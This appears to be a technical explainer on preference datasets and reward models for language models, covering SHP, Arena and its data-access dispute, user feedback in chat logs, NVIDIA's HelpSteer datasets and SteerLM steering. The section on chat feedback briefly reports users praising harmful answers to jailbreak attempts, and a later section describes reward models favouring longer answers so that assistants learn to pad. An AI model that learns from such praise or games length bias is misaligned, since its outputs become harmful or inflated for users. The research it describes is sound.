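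Evidence also conflicts on whether it helps to select pairs with large score gaps. On the cooking subreddit, Stanford got better predictions for most test pairs by training on fewer comparisons with larger gaps. *WorldPM* (2025), which uses votes from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, grouped pairs by score gap and found that the size of the gap made no real difference to the reward model. Both results concern how well a model predicts preferences, so they can't show whether voters were rewarding help or entertainment.

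Developers still use SHP. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* trains models on four of SHP's subject areas and uses SteamSHP to measure their alignment. SteamSHP is a preference model that Stanford trained on SHP and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so an assistant tested this way can gain points for matching Reddit users' tastes.

### Votes between anonymous models: Arena

On the website Arena, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its main mode. A visitor enters a prompt, the site picks two models, and their answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. Arena doesn't define "better", so one visitor may vote for accuracy and another for charm.

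The site opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. By then, it had more than 5 million monthly users. It uses their votes to rank models on a public leaderboard, and it releases some of the votes, which researchers can use for training.

That portion was large at first. Visitors cast about 53,000 votes in the first three months, and LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, published 33,000 conversations with their votes (*Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, 2023). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 240,000 votes by early 2024. The operators later released a set of 100,000 conversations and, in July 2025, another 140,000 drawn from votes cast since that April (LMArena, 2025). They have also published about 1.9 million results without the prompts, which can be used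 to rank models but not to train a reward model, because that requires the text.

The July 2025 release also includes sessions with more than one vote. Since May 2025, visitors who vote have been able to continue the conversation with two newly chosen models, which both receive the previous winner's answer as part of it. About 70% of the votes are the first in their session, and the longest session has 118 votes. Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds, but their results fell less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Later votes therefore partly measure how well a model continues from another model's answer. Each vote is numbered within its session, so a developer can keep only the first.

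*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), a smaller release, contains 6,858 comparisons in which people tried out two working websites built by AI agents and chose one. It includes only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes on the sites, which should remove many careless clicks. It also leaves out ties, so the data can't show when both sites were equally good or equally bad.

### The dispute over who gets Arena's data

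Companies can receive much more of Arena's data than the public does. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a company that hosts its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. If a third party hosts the model, its developer must rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving that model, including the votes. A company can therefore collect more prompts if it enters more models or if Arena shows its models more often.

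Singh and colleagues studied data covering 2 million Arena votes. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all prompts and Google 19.2%, while another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models. They also found that Meta had 27 private test versions on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, whereas no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%.

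LMArena disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, putting the share of open models at 40.9% and accusing Singh and colleagues of reporting only 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. But Singh and colleagues do count open-weight models, in a separate category. Their two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena also argued that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large labs tested more because they built more. It showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. These may be good reasons for the unequal access, but they don't disprove it.

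It is less clear whether companies had known the rules. LMSYS (2024) had announced that it worked with open-source and commercial developers on preview testing, so the practice was public. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would state explicitly that everyone could test multiple versions, which suggests that the old policy was unclear. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still calls the private testing undisclosed.

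Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures to estimate how much the extra data might help. They compared each resulting model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
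| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena's data clearly helped with Arena-style prompts but did not improve general knowledge. LMArena objected that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment couldn't show how human visitors would vote. That is a fair objection to the claim about rankings. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it is better evidence for the value of the conversations than for the value of the votes.

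Arena has now written this unequal access into its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026. The policy allows every developer to test several unreleased models and promises those who do conversation data to help them improve their models. The public gets "a fraction" of the data. LMArena also launched a paid evaluation service for AI developers and other companies in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026.

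### Feedback in ordinary chats

Some chat services also let users rate responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each rating applies to a single response and usually comes without a reason. DPO needs pairs of responses, but a related method called KTO can train on single responses marked as good or bad.

Users also react in words, and their complaints often explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat came from a service that offered free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. The researchers labelled a small sample by hand, counting praise, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. By this broad definition, feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second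 messages from users in the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample and 30 of 34 in the WildChat sample, and most of it was negative.

In the Arena chats, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would also reward those harmful answers.

Finding feedback automatically was also difficult. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to search whole conversations for feedback, then compared its labels with their own. About 61% of the messages the model flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. The labels in this kind of dataset are therefore a language model's guesses about users' opinions.

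Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints help training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 prompts that had drawn complaints, using either the prompt alone or both the prompt and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models from 2023 to imitate these answers. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen prompts. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder tasks from WildBench. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

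| Training | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised prompts | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

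Using the complaints gave the best MT-Bench scores but lower WildBench scores than the control, which used new answers to random prompts. In the Arena chats, using complaints improved Vicuna's MT-Bench score but not Mistral's, and both models again scored lower on WildBench than with the control. Random prompts worked so well that much of Mistral's improvement must have come from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model.

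One possible reason is that a complaint can change the request. Suppose a user asks for a summary, gets three sentences and then wants more detail. The model is then trained to give the new, longer answer to the original message, which didn't ask for detail. Liu and colleagues suggest that this teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps little on WildBench, where instructions are usually clear and complete.

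*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a more selective method that doesn't need a stronger model. In one of its examples, a user wants a plain YES or NO on whether water is wet, the model says yes and adds a few words, and the user complains. The method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its answer if it had known about the complaint. The training signal for a token is

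ln(probability with the complaint) − ln(probability without it)

If the complaint lowers the probability of an added word from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is −1.61, and training makes that word less likely there. The "yes" can keep its probability because the user didn't object to it. The method depends on how the model interprets the follow-up message, which may be a new request rather than a complaint.

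### The sources side by side

The choice of responses also limits what a judge can express. Community Alignment, a later dataset, offers people deliberately varied responses. The table compares the sources by the four questions and does not cover this issue.

| Source | Who wrote the prompts? | Who or what wrote the responses? | Who judged? | What was the judge asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Mostly volunteers | Other volunteers | To rank replies by written guidelines |
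| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Paid workers | Language models | The worker in the conversation | Which response is more helpful and honest |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Paid workers | Language models | The worker in the conversation | Which response is more harmful |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters | Nothing; researchers inferred a preference |
| Arena | Visitors | Two unnamed models | The same visitor | Which response is better, with options for a tie or both bad |
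| Chat logs | Users | Language models | The same user, as interpreted by a language model | Usually nothing |

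## Rating separate qualities of an answer: the HelpSteer datasets

Because a comparison doesn't record why a response won, a reward model can learn to favour features that often accompany good answers but don't make them good. Thorough answers, for example, tend to be longer than careless ones. If the chosen response is the longer one in 65 of 100 comparisons, a reward model that only counted words would get those 65 right. Even if annotators chose the longer responses for their detail, the labels don't include that reason, so an assistant trained with the reward model may learn to pad its answers.

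In an attribute rating, the annotator scores one named quality of one response, such as correctness or verbosity, on a fixed scale. To give an overall preference, the annotator compares two responses and weighs all their qualities at once. If a long answer and a short one are equally accurate, they can get the same score for correctness and different scores for verbosity, regardless of which one the annotator prefers. A model trained on such scores may therefore learn to distinguish how long an answer is from how good it is.

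### What HelpSteer's annotators rated

The best-known public ratings of this kind come from a series of datasets by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *HelpSteer* that their earlier models, trained on OpenAssistant's ratings, gave some answers that were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. The models were also weak at tasks such as summarising or extracting facts, where the user supplies a text to work on. OpenAssistant had few prompts of this kind, perhaps because volunteers found them long and unappealing.

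HelpSteer contains 37,120 responses to about 10,000 prompts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half of the prompts, and the researchers generated the rest from templates. One NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. Paid annotators then scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, independently of the other responses to the same prompt. As the number of responses grows, scoring them separately takes less work than comparing every pair. Four responses need four ratings or six comparisons, while ten need ten ratings or 45 comparisons. However, each rating means filling in five scales.

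In one example from the annotators' guidelines, the user supplies a passage about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary. One response only copies the passage's first sentence, and another is a proper summary. The last two columns give their scores.

| Quality | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 | Copied sentence | Proper summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Does everything the user wanted | 0 | 4 |
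| Correctness | All wrong, or no attempt at the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 1 | 4 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | Children can understand it | An expert could have written it | 1 | 2 |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Very long or wordy for this prompt | 1 | 2 |

Helpfulness is an overall judgment, much like a preference, but it applies to a single response and uses a fixed scale. For complexity and verbosity, a high or low score is not good or bad in itself. A beginner may want an answer that scores 1 for complexity, and a specialist may want one that scores 4. Verbosity also depends on the prompt, so a two-line answer is verbose if the user only needed a yes or no.

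The copied sentence gets only 1 for correctness, although it is as accurate as the passage it came from. HelpSteer's definition of correctness includes completeness, so a response that barely attempts the task loses points for both correctness and helpfulness.

OpenAssistant's volunteers had also rated answers on separate attributes, including creativity, humor and quality, which is the closest match to helpfulness. Wang and colleagues argue that creativity and humor can improve a story but don't help a model sort texts into categories, and may be unwelcome in formal business settings. The ratings are consistent with this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with quality is 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humor, whereas in HelpSteer the correlation with helpfulness is 0.85 for correctness and 0.63 for coherence.

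A quality that correlates weakly with helpfulness can still be useful to rate, because a score that always rises and falls with helpfulness adds no information. Humor is worth rating separately because a good answer can have a lot of it or none. Whether HelpSteer's choice of qualities is better therefore depends on the purpose. Correctness and coherence help explain what makes an answer good, while humor, complexity and verbosity are better candidates for settings a user might want to adjust.

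### HelpSteer2: real prompts and more varied responses

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five scales as HelpSteer but changed almost everything else. More than 95% of the new prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers grouped these prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them, giving extra weight to the most complex prompts. The average prompt was 713 characters long, compared with 2,492 in HelpSteer, because few of these users had pasted in a document.

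The researchers kept only the users' side of each conversation, to avoid licensing restrictions on ChatGPT's answers. In about 29% of the samples, the prompt has several turns, and an NVIDIA model wrote new answers for the assistant's earlier turns. A user's follow-up question may therefore refer to something that was only in the original answer.

Each prompt has two responses, always from different sources. NVIDIA's models, which ranged from 8 to 340 billion parameters, wrote about 86% of the responses, the open model Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote 6%. This gave annotators a wider range of styles and mistakes to judge than four responses from a single model.

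In HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response, compared with one in HelpSteer. They rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a clearly higher score. This made the scores more consistent but less independent, since they now contain some of the information a comparison would provide. The dataset has 21,362 rated responses in 10,681 pairs. NVIDIA first published only average scores and later added the individual ones, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*.

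### Are the qualities really separate?

Wang and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the helpfulness score of each HelpSteer response from its other four scores. The formula explained 73.0% of the variance, or spread, in the helpfulness scores. The researchers concluded that the four qualities together give a comprehensive understanding of what makes a response helpful.

Correctness alone explains almost all of that 73.0%. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525, and squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one score explains alone, in this case 72.7%. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity to the formula raises the total by only about 0.3 percentage points. Each contribution is statistically significant, but with 37,000 responses even a tiny effect can be. Coherence also correlates fairly strongly with helpfulness, but it adds little once correctness is known.

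The figure also can't show that correctness made annotators find a response helpful. The same person filled in all five scales, so someone who liked a response may have scored it generously on everything. The unexplained 27% could come from unrated qualities, such as tone, or from annotators using the scales inconsistently.

The correlations with helpfulness changed considerably in HelpSteer2.

| Score or measure | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
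|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important because the newer models nearly always wrote coherently. Average coherence did rise, from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. But the correlation for correctness could have risen even if annotators' priorities had stayed the same. Averaging several people's scores removes some of the random error that weakens correlations. Correlations also tend to be stronger when scores are more spread out. In HelpSteer2, the correctness scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.27 instead of 0.99, while the coherence scores were bunched more closely near the top of the scale.

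Correctness and helpfulness are almost the same label in HelpSteer2, since each explains 89% of the variance in the other. The data contain few clear examples of answers that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful despite being wrong, so it will be hard for a model to learn the difference between the two qualities.

Wang and colleagues take the fall in the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness to mean that verbosity influenced annotators less, so that a reward model can learn that long answers aren't much more helpful. But a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits the data. If responses with verbosity scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 had helpfulness scores of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, the correlation would be 0, even though annotators preferred answers of medium length.

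Something like this may have happened. HelpSteer's responses averaged 497 characters and a verbosity score of 1.53, so many were short enough that more detail would have helped. HelpSteer2's averaged 1,493 characters and a score of 2.00, the middle of the scale, where extra words are as likely to hurt as to help. The correlation of 0.06 makes it unlikely that annotators consistently preferred wordier answers across the whole dataset, but they may have done so for some kinds of prompt.

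### A reward model with five outputs

NVIDIA trained a regression reward model on HelpSteer2. Its added layer has five outputs instead of one, and each output predicts the score for one quality. Training minimises the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predictions and the annotators' scores.

The proper summary of the blue light passage has scores of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2. Suppose the reward model predicts 3.5, 3.8, 4, 2.5 and 2. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.04, 0, 0.25 and 0, and the loss is their average, 0.108. If the model added 1 to every prediction, the loss would rise to 1.028.

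Adding the same constant to the rewards for all answers to a prompt leaves a Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so those rewards can't safely be compared across prompts. Regression trains the model to predict ratings on a defined scale, so a helpfulness score of 3 should mean "mostly helpful" for any prompt. In tests for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found that regression scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, while the rewards from their best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

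Developers can use comparable scores to filter training data. For example, they can discard every answer with a predicted helpfulness below 3, even if the answers respond to different prompts.

However, the scores are less comparable when annotators' standards vary. One annotator may give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4, and an answer to a simple question may earn a 4 more easily than an equally skilful answer to a hard one. A model trained on the scores by regression would learn these inconsistencies too.

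Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward, so the five scores have to become one again. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues used the formula

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

which gives the proper summary 7.6 and the copied sentence 2.6. Coherence accounts for 1.8 of the copied sentence's points, so the response gets most of its credit for being clearly written. Complexity and verbosity don't count at all. The researchers chose these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench. The weights are thus a technical choice, and another developer could reasonably value clarity or brevity more.

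Wang and colleagues argue that explicitly learning to predict verbosity helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. Later results in *HelpSteer2-Preference* show little evidence of a large benefit. A regression model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on all five qualities scored 92.4. The evidence is mixed, though, because the five-quality model did slightly better on the difficult chat comparisons, at 85.5 against 84.2. Separate scores are still useful for inspecting a reward model's judgements and for training models whose style users can adjust, which a single helpfulness score can't support.

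### From ratings to preferences and comments

NVIDIA kept the HelpSteer name but gradually moved away from numerical attribute ratings.

| Dataset | Size | Attribute ratings | Other human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, 2023 | 37,120 responses | Five | None |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | 10,681 pairs | Five | None at first |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | 9,125 pairs | Kept from HelpSteer2 | Preferences and written reasons |
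| HelpSteer3, 2025 | 81,642 responses with comments | None, apart from a verdict on helpfulness | Comments and edited responses |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Collected, but not part of the preference data | Preferences |

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators comparing two responses couldn't declare a tie, although they could reject both as invalid. They often disagreed about the winner, and 7,118 pairs had a clear one after averaging. Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They also dealt with padding directly by telling annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

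The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores. Even so, a reward model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on the new preference labels scored 93.7 on RewardBench, slightly higher than the best model trained on either kind of label alone.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the numerical scores with written comments, on the grounds that fixed qualities aren't specific enough. A developer can't tell from a low correctness score where the mistake is, which is a real problem if the response runs to thousands of words. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each response. The comments kept a five-level helpfulness rating, since each had to begin by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful.

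A separate group of annotators then used the comments to improve the responses. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they disliked. They also had a reason to cut text, because deleting is easier than writing. These bad edits made responses 122 characters shorter on average, while good edits made them 33 characters longer. NVIDIA kept some of the bad edits as rejected examples. It used the dataset to train one model to comment on a draft and another to revise it.

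The same prompts and responses also appear in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Its annotators still scored the five qualities, now from 1 to 5, and ticked boxes for faults such as missing information or repetition, but the preference data include neither the scores nor the ticked boxes. By then, the form labelled correctness "Correctness/Completeness", which makes clear that the rating covers both.

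Longer answers could still mislead reward models. In the RM-Bench test, a reward model chooses between a correct answer and one with a deliberate mistake. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on the English preferences chose the correct short answer 84.6% of the time when the wrong answer was also short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual preferences, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both models learned from overall preferences, so the lack of attribute ratings can't explain the difference. The two datasets had different prompts and annotators, which may have mattered more.

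Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, returned to rating separate qualities, this time with yes-or-no questions. They argue that five-point scales are hard to apply consistently because people disagree about what deserves a 3 or a 4. The difference between a concise response and a very concise one is even harder to agree on. Asking only whether a response is concise leaves less room for disagreement.

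They used a language model to turn HelpSteer3's comments into answers to questions of this kind. For example, a complaint that a program lacks explanatory notes becomes a "no" to whether the program includes them. The model had to cite the words in the comment that supported each answer. The researchers then kept only qualities that all three annotators had mentioned in similar terms, which reduced about 1.2 million extracted judgements to roughly 100,000. These covered 1,414 distinct qualities, with clarity, accuracy and relevance among the most common. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126 judgements, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label in 88.9% of cases.

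The resulting reward model reads a prompt, a response and a named quality. Its reward is

ln(probability of "yes") − ln(probability of "no")

so a response that it considers 90% likely to be concise gets ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Unlike HelpSteer2's regression model, it isn't limited to five qualities that someone chose in advance.

Wang and colleagues compared this model with a Bradley–Terry model and another trained only to judge whether a response was helpful. All three used the same prompts and responses. JudgeBench tests whether a model can recognise correct answers in areas such as reasoning and coding.

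| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many qualities, told which one to judge in each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Trained on many qualities, always told to judge accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |

The model that could judge many qualities did best when the researchers chose a suitable quality for each part of the test. When they had it judge accuracy every time, it lost its entire advantage over the helpfulness-only model on JudgeBench and almost half of it on RM-Bench. Much of the advantage therefore depended on someone knowing which quality mattered for each task.

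## Training models that users can adjust

The reward model in *RLBFF* did best when someone chose which quality it should judge. A steerable model offers users a similar choice by letting them set how verbose or humorous its answers should be. RLHF and DPO usually train an assistant towards a single idea of a good answer, so a user who finds the answers too long can ask for shorter ones but has no setting to change.

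Attribute ratings make it possible to train models with settings that users can adjust. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method NVIDIA developed for this before it collected HelpSteer.

### How SteerLM works

The first step is to train an attribute prediction model, a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs attribute ratings as a line of text. For the attributes, Dong and colleagues chose seven of the labels in OpenAssistant, including quality, humor and toxicity, and converted each to a whole number from 0 to 9. They trained the model with the same loss as in SFT, computed only on the label tokens.

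This model then labels a larger collection of data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has no attribute ratings, so the model's predictions made all 348,600 of its conversations usable. The model also relabelled OpenAssistant's conversations, because some volunteers were stricter than others and Dong and colleagues expected a single model's ratings to be more consistent.

In the third step, attribute-conditioned training, a new model learns to write responses from inputs that include the labels. The example below combines the start of a label string from *SteerLM* with an answer the finished model gave when humor was set to 9.

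| Part of the training text | Content | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What's a good way to spend a day? | No |
| Labels | quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9, followed by the other four labels in the same form | No |
| Response | By spending it with you, of course! | Yes |

The loss for this example is

−Σ ln P(token | prompt, labels, earlier tokens of the response)

with the sum running over the tokens of the response. Most answers to this question would list activities, so a model that saw only the prompt would give the joke a low probability. The label "humor:9" makes the joke easier to predict, and the model reduces its loss by learning what the label means.

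Bad answers are useful for the same reason. Ordinary SFT on a careless answer teaches a model to be careless, but putting "quality:1" in front of the answer teaches the model what low quality looks like. Dong and colleagues could therefore train on all 48,800 OpenAssistant conversations in the release without filtering out the poor ones. When they tested the model, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0.

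In an optional last step, the model generates several responses to each training prompt, using label combinations from the training data in which quality is 9. The attribute prediction model rates these responses, and a second round of fine-tuning uses those ratings as labels. For example, a response generated with a humor label of 9 but rated 4 is labeled 4 in this round.

Dong and colleagues added these components one at a time to a 43-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 80 questions, and the table gives the total as a percentage of ChatGPT's score. ChatGPT was then based on GPT-3.5.

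| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant text without labels | 79.7% |
| With the volunteers' labels | 96.2% |
| Plus extra training on the 3,400 best-rated samples | 98.1% |
| With predicted labels in place of the volunteers' | 102.7% |
| Plus HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| Plus training on the model's own responses | 104.2% |

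Adding labels to the input produced most of the improvement. Replacing the volunteers' labels with predictions added another 4.6 points, which is consistent with the predictions removing some noise. They may also remove real differences of opinion, and this test doesn't separate the two effects. The final step added only half a point, and NVIDIA dropped that step when training its next model on HelpSteer.

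These scores probably overstate SteerLM's quality somewhat, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT's 1,193. Twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM to ChatGPT, with an estimated win rate of 59%, but the confidence intervals for the two models' ratings overlap.

### What each label adds

HelpSteer allowed a cleaner test of the labels. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings for nine qualities, using the ratings in both OpenAssistant and HelpSteer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on OpenAssistant's text with the predicted labels. The fine-tuning used none of HelpSteer's responses, so the researchers could remove HelpSteer's labels without changing the text.

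They measured the results with MT-Bench, the chat test graded by GPT-4, and with TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers over false ones. The reading grade is the US school year for which a text is suitable, estimated from word and sentence length.

| Labels in the input | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Reading grade | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
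| All nine | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.7 | 1,193 |
| All but helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.6 | 1,086 |
| All but correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 9.0 | 1,175 |
| All but coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.3 | 1,170 |
| All but complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.0 | 1,143 |
| All but verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.3 | 1,022 |
| Only OpenAssistant's | 6.90 | 0.539 | 7.9 | 825 |
| Only HelpSteer's | 7.36 | 0.556 | 8.5 | 1,022 |
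| None (ordinary SFT) | 6.29 | 0.493 | 7.9 | 604 |

Adding HelpSteer's labels alone raised the MT-Bench score by 1.07 points, more than the 0.61 points from adding OpenAssistant's alone. Adding both raised it by 1.25 points.

Length explains part of this, since the model with all nine labels wrote answers twice as long as those from the model with none. But it can't explain everything, because removing the correctness label left answers almost as long as before and still lowered the score by 0.62, more than removing any other single label did.

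Wang and colleagues write that removing a label also lowers performance on whatever that label describes. This is true of the two style labels. Removing the complexity label lowered reading grade more than removing any other single label, and removing the verbosity label reduced length the most. The evidence is much weaker for correctness. The TruthfulQA score fell by 0.014 without the correctness label but by 0.040 without the verbosity label, which has no obvious connection with truth. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be chance, but the labels for correctness and coherence don't look like separate controls.

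The same paper tests SteerLM against methods that learn from comparisons between responses. RLHF on HH-RLHF reached 7.21 on MT-Bench and took five times as much computation as SteerLM, while DPO reached 6.98 at best. The methods were trained on different data, so better ratings may account for some of SteerLM's lead.

### SteerLM 2.0: working out the ideal response

Attribute-conditioned training teaches a model to imitate labelled text, but does not check whether a new answer has the attributes the user requested. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues developed SteerLM 2.0, which starts by defining what an ideal steerable model would do.

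Write x for the prompt, y for a response and a for the requested attributes. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) P(y | x) / Σ P(a | x, y′) P(y′ | x)

where the sum covers every possible response y′. The denominator is the same for all responses to a prompt, so

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) P(y | x)

The last factor is the probability that an ordinary SFT model would write the response, and the other is the probability that the response would earn the requested ratings. A one-word answer to a hard question may earn a verbosity rating of 0, but it is still unlikely if the SFT model would almost never write it.

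This formula has the same form as the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability by exp(reward / β). The two are identical when the reward is ln P(a | x, y) and β is 1, but SteerLM 2.0 has a separate reward for every combination of settings.

NVIDIA's reward model predicts a rating, such as 3 out of 4, and the formula needs a probability. Wang and colleagues convert one into the other with a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to the range from 0 to 1. They first divide the rating by 4, which gives r = 0.75. The two parameters of the curve are then

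α = 24r = 18 and β = 24 − α = 6

(this β has nothing to do with the one in RLHF). The mean is 18/24, or 0.75 again, and the standard deviation is

√(αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))) = √(108 / 14,400) ≈ 0.087

or about 0.35 rating points on the original scale. If each rating covers the half point on either side of it, a prediction of 3 means a probability of about 86% for a rating of 3, 6% for a 4, and nearly all the rest for a 2. The researchers chose 24 because it matched the spread of ratings in their training data.

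Sampling from the ideal model directly would mean summing over every possible response, which is as hopeless as it was for DPO. Instead, the original SteerLM model generates ten responses to each prompt, and each response gets an importance weight:

w = P(a | x, y) P(y | x) / Q(y | a, x)

Q is the probability that the original SteerLM model assigns to the response. Dividing by Q corrects for responses this model generates too often.

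Suppose a user requests a verbosity of 1, and the model generates two responses. The shorter one has an 80% chance of being rated 1, but SteerLM generates it twice as often as the SFT model does, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The longer one has a 20% chance, and both models generate it equally often, so its weight is 0.2. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33.

Training compares the weights with the new model's own probabilities, divided by Q and rescaled in the same way. The new model starts as a copy of the original, so both values are 0.5 at first. The weights differ from these values by +0.17 and −0.17, so training makes the short response more likely and the longer one less likely. Once the model's values match the weights, training on these two responses no longer changes the model.

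Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 70B. After two rounds, SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.17 for the original SteerLM, 8.13 for RLHF, 8.09 for the best DPO model and 7.96 for SFT. A newer version of GPT-4 graded the answers, so these scores aren't comparable with the 7.54 for Llama 2. On TruthfulQA and two other chat tests, SteerLM 2.0 did no better than SFT.

None of this shows that SteerLM 2.0 follows a user's settings more closely. The method is designed to match any combination of attributes a user requests, and in theory training should cover many of them. Wang and colleagues wanted good answers above all, so they trained and tested it on only one combination, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and the other two attributes at 2.

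### How far the controls reach

NVIDIA's published steering tests used the original method and changed one setting at a time. Verbosity had the clearest effect. When Wang and colleagues raised it in their HelpSteer model, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters.

Raising complexity moved the reading grade only from 8.5 to 9.1, a little over half a school year. The measure may understate the change, because it counts syllables and words, not ideas. Asked what gravity is, the model at low complexity described a pull that keeps planets in orbit and causes tides, while at high complexity it described the curvature of spacetime. That difference would seem larger to a reader than the scores suggest, though this is only one example and may not be typical.

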